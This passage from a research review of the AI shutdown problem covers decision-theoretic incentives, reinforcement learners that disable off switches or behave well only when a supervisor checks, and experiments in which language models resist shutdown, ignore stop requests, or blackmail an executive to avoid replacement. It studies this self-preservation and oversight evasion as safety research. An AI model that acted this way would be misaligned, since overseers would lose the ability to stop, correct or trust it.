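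A request to stop can change the agent's decision in two ways. First, it can change the agent's beliefs, because a human who interferes probably has a reason. Suppose the agent gets 10 for finishing and −100 if its work causes a disaster, and a request raises the probability of disaster from 1 to 20 per cent. The expected value of continuing then falls from 8.9 to −12, so the agent would rather stop and get 0. The off-switch game relies on the same mechanism. Second, the agent can have preferences about the request itself. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would care whether it had blocked the button after someone asked it to stop, although Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to this.

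Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button. But developers can't yet predict or explain their systems' behaviour well enough to be confident that this dislike would be general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances. Thorstad replies that agents need this specific dislike only if they are otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which he says nobody has established. He thinks agents that don't always do what people want are very different from agents that disregard an emphatic warning about disaster.

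Thorstad's argument weakens the inference from the theorems to extinction, but it is less reassuring to someone designing an off switch. An overseer may need to stop an agent for reasons far less serious than a catastrophe, and a request gives the agent in the running example no reason to stop, because it gets 10 for finishing its task and values nothing else. Designers who want the agent to respond to the request have to build that into its objective.

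### Agents that seek shutdown

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that the agent not try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement, because perhaps an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should encourage people to stop it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and considers making shutdown the agent's primary goal, with useful work as a secondary goal for when it can't get itself shut down. Martin and colleagues, and Goldstein and Robinson, discussed similar ideas earlier.

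Conitzer's agent works inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, fast shutdown button outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also let the agent out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they fear the agent might gain unrestricted web access, they can tell it about a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

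The effect depends on the agent's ability. Suppose shutting down is worth 100 to the agent, its ordinary work is worth 10, and trying to escape leaves no time for work. The agent tries to escape only if it thinks its chance of success is above 10 per cent. A weak agent therefore does its work, while one strong enough to escape shuts itself down. The control test correctly flags the button in this design, because the designers deliberately gave the agent an incentive to control it.

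Conitzer doesn't claim that the proposal is ready to use. The agent might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first change the world to make sure the shutdown succeeds. An agent whose goal is to press the button might press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to shut down might find a harmful way to do so without the button. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the agent aims to shut down by pressing the button.

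People could also undermine the safeguard. Each time an agent shut itself down, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, until the agent could do dangerous things without being able to reach the button. Or people might come to depend on an agent that worked well for years before it found a way out and shut itself down. Designers can, however, combine the proposal with other safety methods and use those to make the secondary goal as harmless as possible.

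### Why the agent may still not obey

Removing a control incentive takes away the agent's reason to interfere with a command, but to obey the command, the agent also needs a reason to act on it. Everitt and colleagues call this reason a *response incentive*. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the agent's decision for some draw of the random inputs. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

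*Human Control* (2023) separates the two questions by giving the agent two decisions:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

At D₁ the agent can influence the human's request H, and at D₂ it decides whether to obey. The control incentive concerns D₁ and the response incentive concerns D₂. S records whether the agent and any subagents have shut down.

Suppose the agent gets 10 for finishing its task and 10 for shutting down, whether or not anyone asked it to. It then has no reason to influence the request at D₁. Both options are equally good at D₂, so ignoring every request is optimal, and there is no response incentive.

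Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. The agent sees the request at D₂, but an optimal agent can ignore the request unless it helps predict the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the task gets finished, the request is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction drops its link to the decision. Designers can keep the link by making the reward depend on the request, or by giving the agent a goal that the request carries information about. If they cut every such connection to prevent manipulation, they also remove the agent's reason to obey the request.

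They can have both properties if they choose the payoffs carefully:

| | Agent stops | Agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks it to stop | 10 | 5 |
| Human doesn't ask | 0 | 10 |

The only optimal policy at D₂ is to stop when asked and continue otherwise, so there is a response incentive on the request. The agent gets 10 either way, so it still gains nothing by influencing the request. But if a copy of the agent could secretly finish the task after the agent appeared to stop, the agent might collect the rewards for both stopping and finishing. And if the task turns out to be worth 18 while the reward for stopping stays at 10, and the agent still loses 5 for continuing after a request, it gets 13 by ignoring the request and 10 by obeying.

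A response incentive alone doesn't guarantee the right response either. In the earlier example with a tampering penalty of 5, the agent that sees the stop command responds by disabling the switch.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that the agent compares options by whether they follow the instruction and uses the task only to break ties. No task, however valuable, can then outweigh an instruction to stop. This ranking settles only how the agent treats an instruction it has received, although they conclude that it solves the shutdown problem. Suppose the agent with the tamper-proof switch uses this ranking and can still lobby its overseer. It will follow the instruction whether or not it lobbies, so the two options tie on obedience and the task decides between them. Lobbying yields 7 and not lobbying yields 6, so the agent lobbies and then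 obeys whatever instruction it gets.

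## Comparing the prediction with how trained agents behave

The graphical tests describe optimal policies, which training may not produce. Small reinforcement learners can learn opposite behaviour towards the same off switch, depending on the algorithm. Some language models have also resisted shutdown, though the reason is harder to identify.

### Reinforcement learners that a supervisor can override

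Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action doesn't always take effect. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. A supervisor who stops the agent changes this probability, and so does a damaged motor. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

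An agent could avoid being overridden by steering towards situations where an override is less likely, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent could also shape its policy to look harmless to the supervisor, and they call the incentive to do that an adversarial policy incentive.

They compared four algorithms. Three keep a table of estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate for the action that took effect towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They calculate that value differently:

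- Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the next state's actions.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the supervisor would allow it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that actually takes effect next.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, keeps no table. It tries variations of a policy and moves towards those that earn more in total.

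In the off-switch environment, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. At one square, a supervisor stops the agent half the time, unless the agent has already pressed a button that disables the switch. In a second environment, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, but random moves then replace 90 per cent of its actions.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
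|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

For each algorithm, every training run ended with the same policy, although the paper gives the number of runs as 15 in one place and 10 in another. Some virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies during training, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

### Why the algorithm matters when the switch is the same

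The switch example with a tampering penalty of 1 shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the agent first decides whether to disable the switch and then tries to finish. All three table-based algorithms learn that finishing is worth 10 and being stopped is worth 0.

Q-learning values the second step at 10, the higher of the two estimates, although the agent finishes only 60 per cent of the time. It scores leaving the switch alone at 10 and disabling it at 9, so the agent leaves the switch alone and gets 6 on average. Empirical Sarsa values the second step at the average reward the agent actually gets, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. It scores leaving the switch alone at 6 and disabling it at 9, so the agent disables the switch. Virtual Sarsa gives the same result as Q-learning because the agent's own policy would choose to finish.

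Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever modified the agent's actions. The proof requires every action to take effect repeatedly in every state, which an override can prevent. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. Its equations sometimes have no solution, so the convergence proof doesn't always apply. An algorithm that simply maximises total reward can have both incentives.

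The path D → B → U exists in the environment whichever algorithm the developers use. But Q-learning solves a problem in which the stop signal has no effect on the utility. To predict behaviour, the analyst has to diagram the problem that the algorithm solves, which may differ from the one the agent faces.

The result can also reverse if Q-learning records the action the agent chose instead of the one that took effect. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would then learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it would learn to disable the off switch. In the example, its estimate for trying to finish would fall from 10 to 6.

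A third environment tests whether agents learn to fool a supervisor. The agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, and gets its choice 90 per cent of the time. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3. The averages below follow from these rewards.

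| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| None (honest policy) | Reality | Does the task | Does the task | 1.8 |

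Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy behaved well only where the supervisor was checking. Although Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earn the least reward, Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function is flawed.

The study found that Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns about the policy it follows. This corrected an earlier hypothesis that algorithms ignore overrides only when they learn about a different policy from the one they follow. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the problem with the override as an ordinary variable between the agent's decision and the next state, to make clear that the agent doesn't observe the override before deciding.

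These results don't apply directly to today's language models, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly towards rewarded behaviour. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, in a single extra environment. It behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

### Language models that expect a shutdown

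Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known shutdown experiment on language models and first reported results in 2025. In the design described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

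The researchers then changed the instructions.

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| It takes priority over literally any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials and a highest resistance rate of 97 per cent under an explicit instruction not to interfere. The table's figure is 72 per cent. The two figures may come from different versions of the experiment, because Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or the system prompt.

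Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to drawing broad conclusions from one study of one harmless task, in which most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, questioned the cause of Palisade's result in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar environment and counted a model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, because a model that first tried to save its work would fail. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 trials per condition.

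| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 trials each. No failures in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and none in 500 with up to about 0.6 per cent.

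Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure whether to put the task or the shutdown first. In 33 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply in the first condition, its written reasoning included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. In the second condition the share was 89 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but think this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

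One commenter replied that a model may recognise that a shutdown would interfere with its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Clearer instructions would then stop the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the source of the goal matters, because if it comes from the prompt, developers could use the prompt to put shutdown first. A Palisade researcher has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete the task, and said the group never attributed it to a survival motive.

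This leaves the question of control incentives open. An agent that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems has an instrumental control incentive even if it has no survival motive. Clearer instructions may have worked by changing what the model was trying to achieve, so that it no longer gained by avoiding shutdown. But a model that just follows the clearest instruction would behave the same way. Trials in which the shutdown came after the task don't separate the two explanations either, because the model had nothing left to gain by avoiding shutdown.

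The results of Anthropic's 2025 tests are harder to explain as models trying to finish a task. According to a passage another commenter quoted, most models blackmailed an executive even when they had no assigned goal and the only conflict was the company's plan to replace them. Anthropic suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the setup.

### Tests of 2026 models

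*ShutdownMod* tested its digitally signed shutdown requests on seven models, using 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' conversations (SWE-chat). Six wordings of the request and ten interruption points per task gave 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line work and 1.4 per cent on developers' conversations.

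Before adding the signature check, the researchers ran a smaller test with plain shutdown requests. They also hid shutdown requests in files and data that the agent read during a task, and the agent should not stop for these. The table gives the results for command-line work.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
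| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests and none of the ones it could check, so doubt about who was asking probably caused much of its non-compliance. Doubt can't explain every case, because 60.8 per cent of the failures to stop in developers' conversations came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

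The wording of the message strongly affected whether models obeyed it, even on the same tasks. During software repairs without the signature check, models ignored 20.6 per cent of warnings about the token budget but only 0.9 per cent of requests from a human overseer, though both messages told the agent to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to finish faster.

*ShutdownMod* measures what an agent does once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. The harness also blocked the task commands that models proposed, so no agent had a real switch to tamper with. Models may also have recognised the tests. Two other language models, acting as judges, gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 for looking like an evaluation, compared with 0.79 for the developers' conversations.

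### Separating an incentive from obedience

An experimenter can learn more when the payoff and the instruction conflict. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models this way, using imaginary marshmallows as rewards. In each of 15 rounds, the model could take a reward or wait. In one version, taking earned 1 and waiting to the end earned 2, but the user told the model to take. In the other, taking in the first round earned 15 and waiting earned 3, but the user told the model to wait. Each model played each version 20 times.

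A model that responds only to the payoff would disobey both instructions, and one that only obeys would follow both. Seven models mostly followed both. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini followed the payoff in almost every trial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always refused the instruction to take the reward and always followed the instruction to wait, so neither obedience nor the payoff alone explains their choices. The twelfth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, usually waited as instructed until the last round and then took the reward, apparently treating the session as over, so disobedience can come from confusion. The models replied in text and had no tools or off switch, so these results may not carry over to agents that can act.

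We can apply the same idea to an off switch by holding the instructions fixed and varying only the payoff that runs through the switch. Suppose the tampering cost in the switch example is 2. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do.

| Situation | Gain from keeping the signal off | Maximises its payoff | Always carries on with its task | Always defers to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
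| Overseer wants a stop 40% of the time | 4 | Disables | Disables | Leaves alone |
| Overseer wants a stop 10% of the time | 1 | Leaves alone | Disables | Leaves alone |
| Overseer wants a stop 40% of the time, but another system finishes the task and the agent gets full credit | 0 | Leaves alone | Disables | Leaves alone |

Only the first agent's behaviour changes with the payoff. An agent that also valued staying on for its own sake, for example at 8, would still disable the switch in the last situation, because 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 is more than 2. The Palisade, Google DeepMind and *ShutdownMod* experiments changed the wording, the timing or the model, but didn't vary the payoff in measured steps.

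Swapping a model's role can also test whether it prefers to stay on. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark called TBSP, in which a model judges a software upgrade, sometimes as the system in use and sometimes as its possible replacement. If the model objects to the cost of switching only when it would be replaced, that suggests a bias towards its own survival.

Experimenters can't easily set a language model's payoff, because the model may treat points mentioned in a prompt as another instruction or ignore them. In an experiment unrelated to shutdown, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often two models completed their tasks. Giving the models more resources on the hardest tasks raised their success rate from 60 to 100 per cent, but this may only have made them more capable.

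Developers could instead set the payoff during training by giving copies of one model different penalties for being stopped. They could then give every copy the same instructions and switch. If the copies with larger penalties tampered more often, and stopped tampering when a shutdown no longer affected their reward, that would be good evidence of an instrumental incentive.
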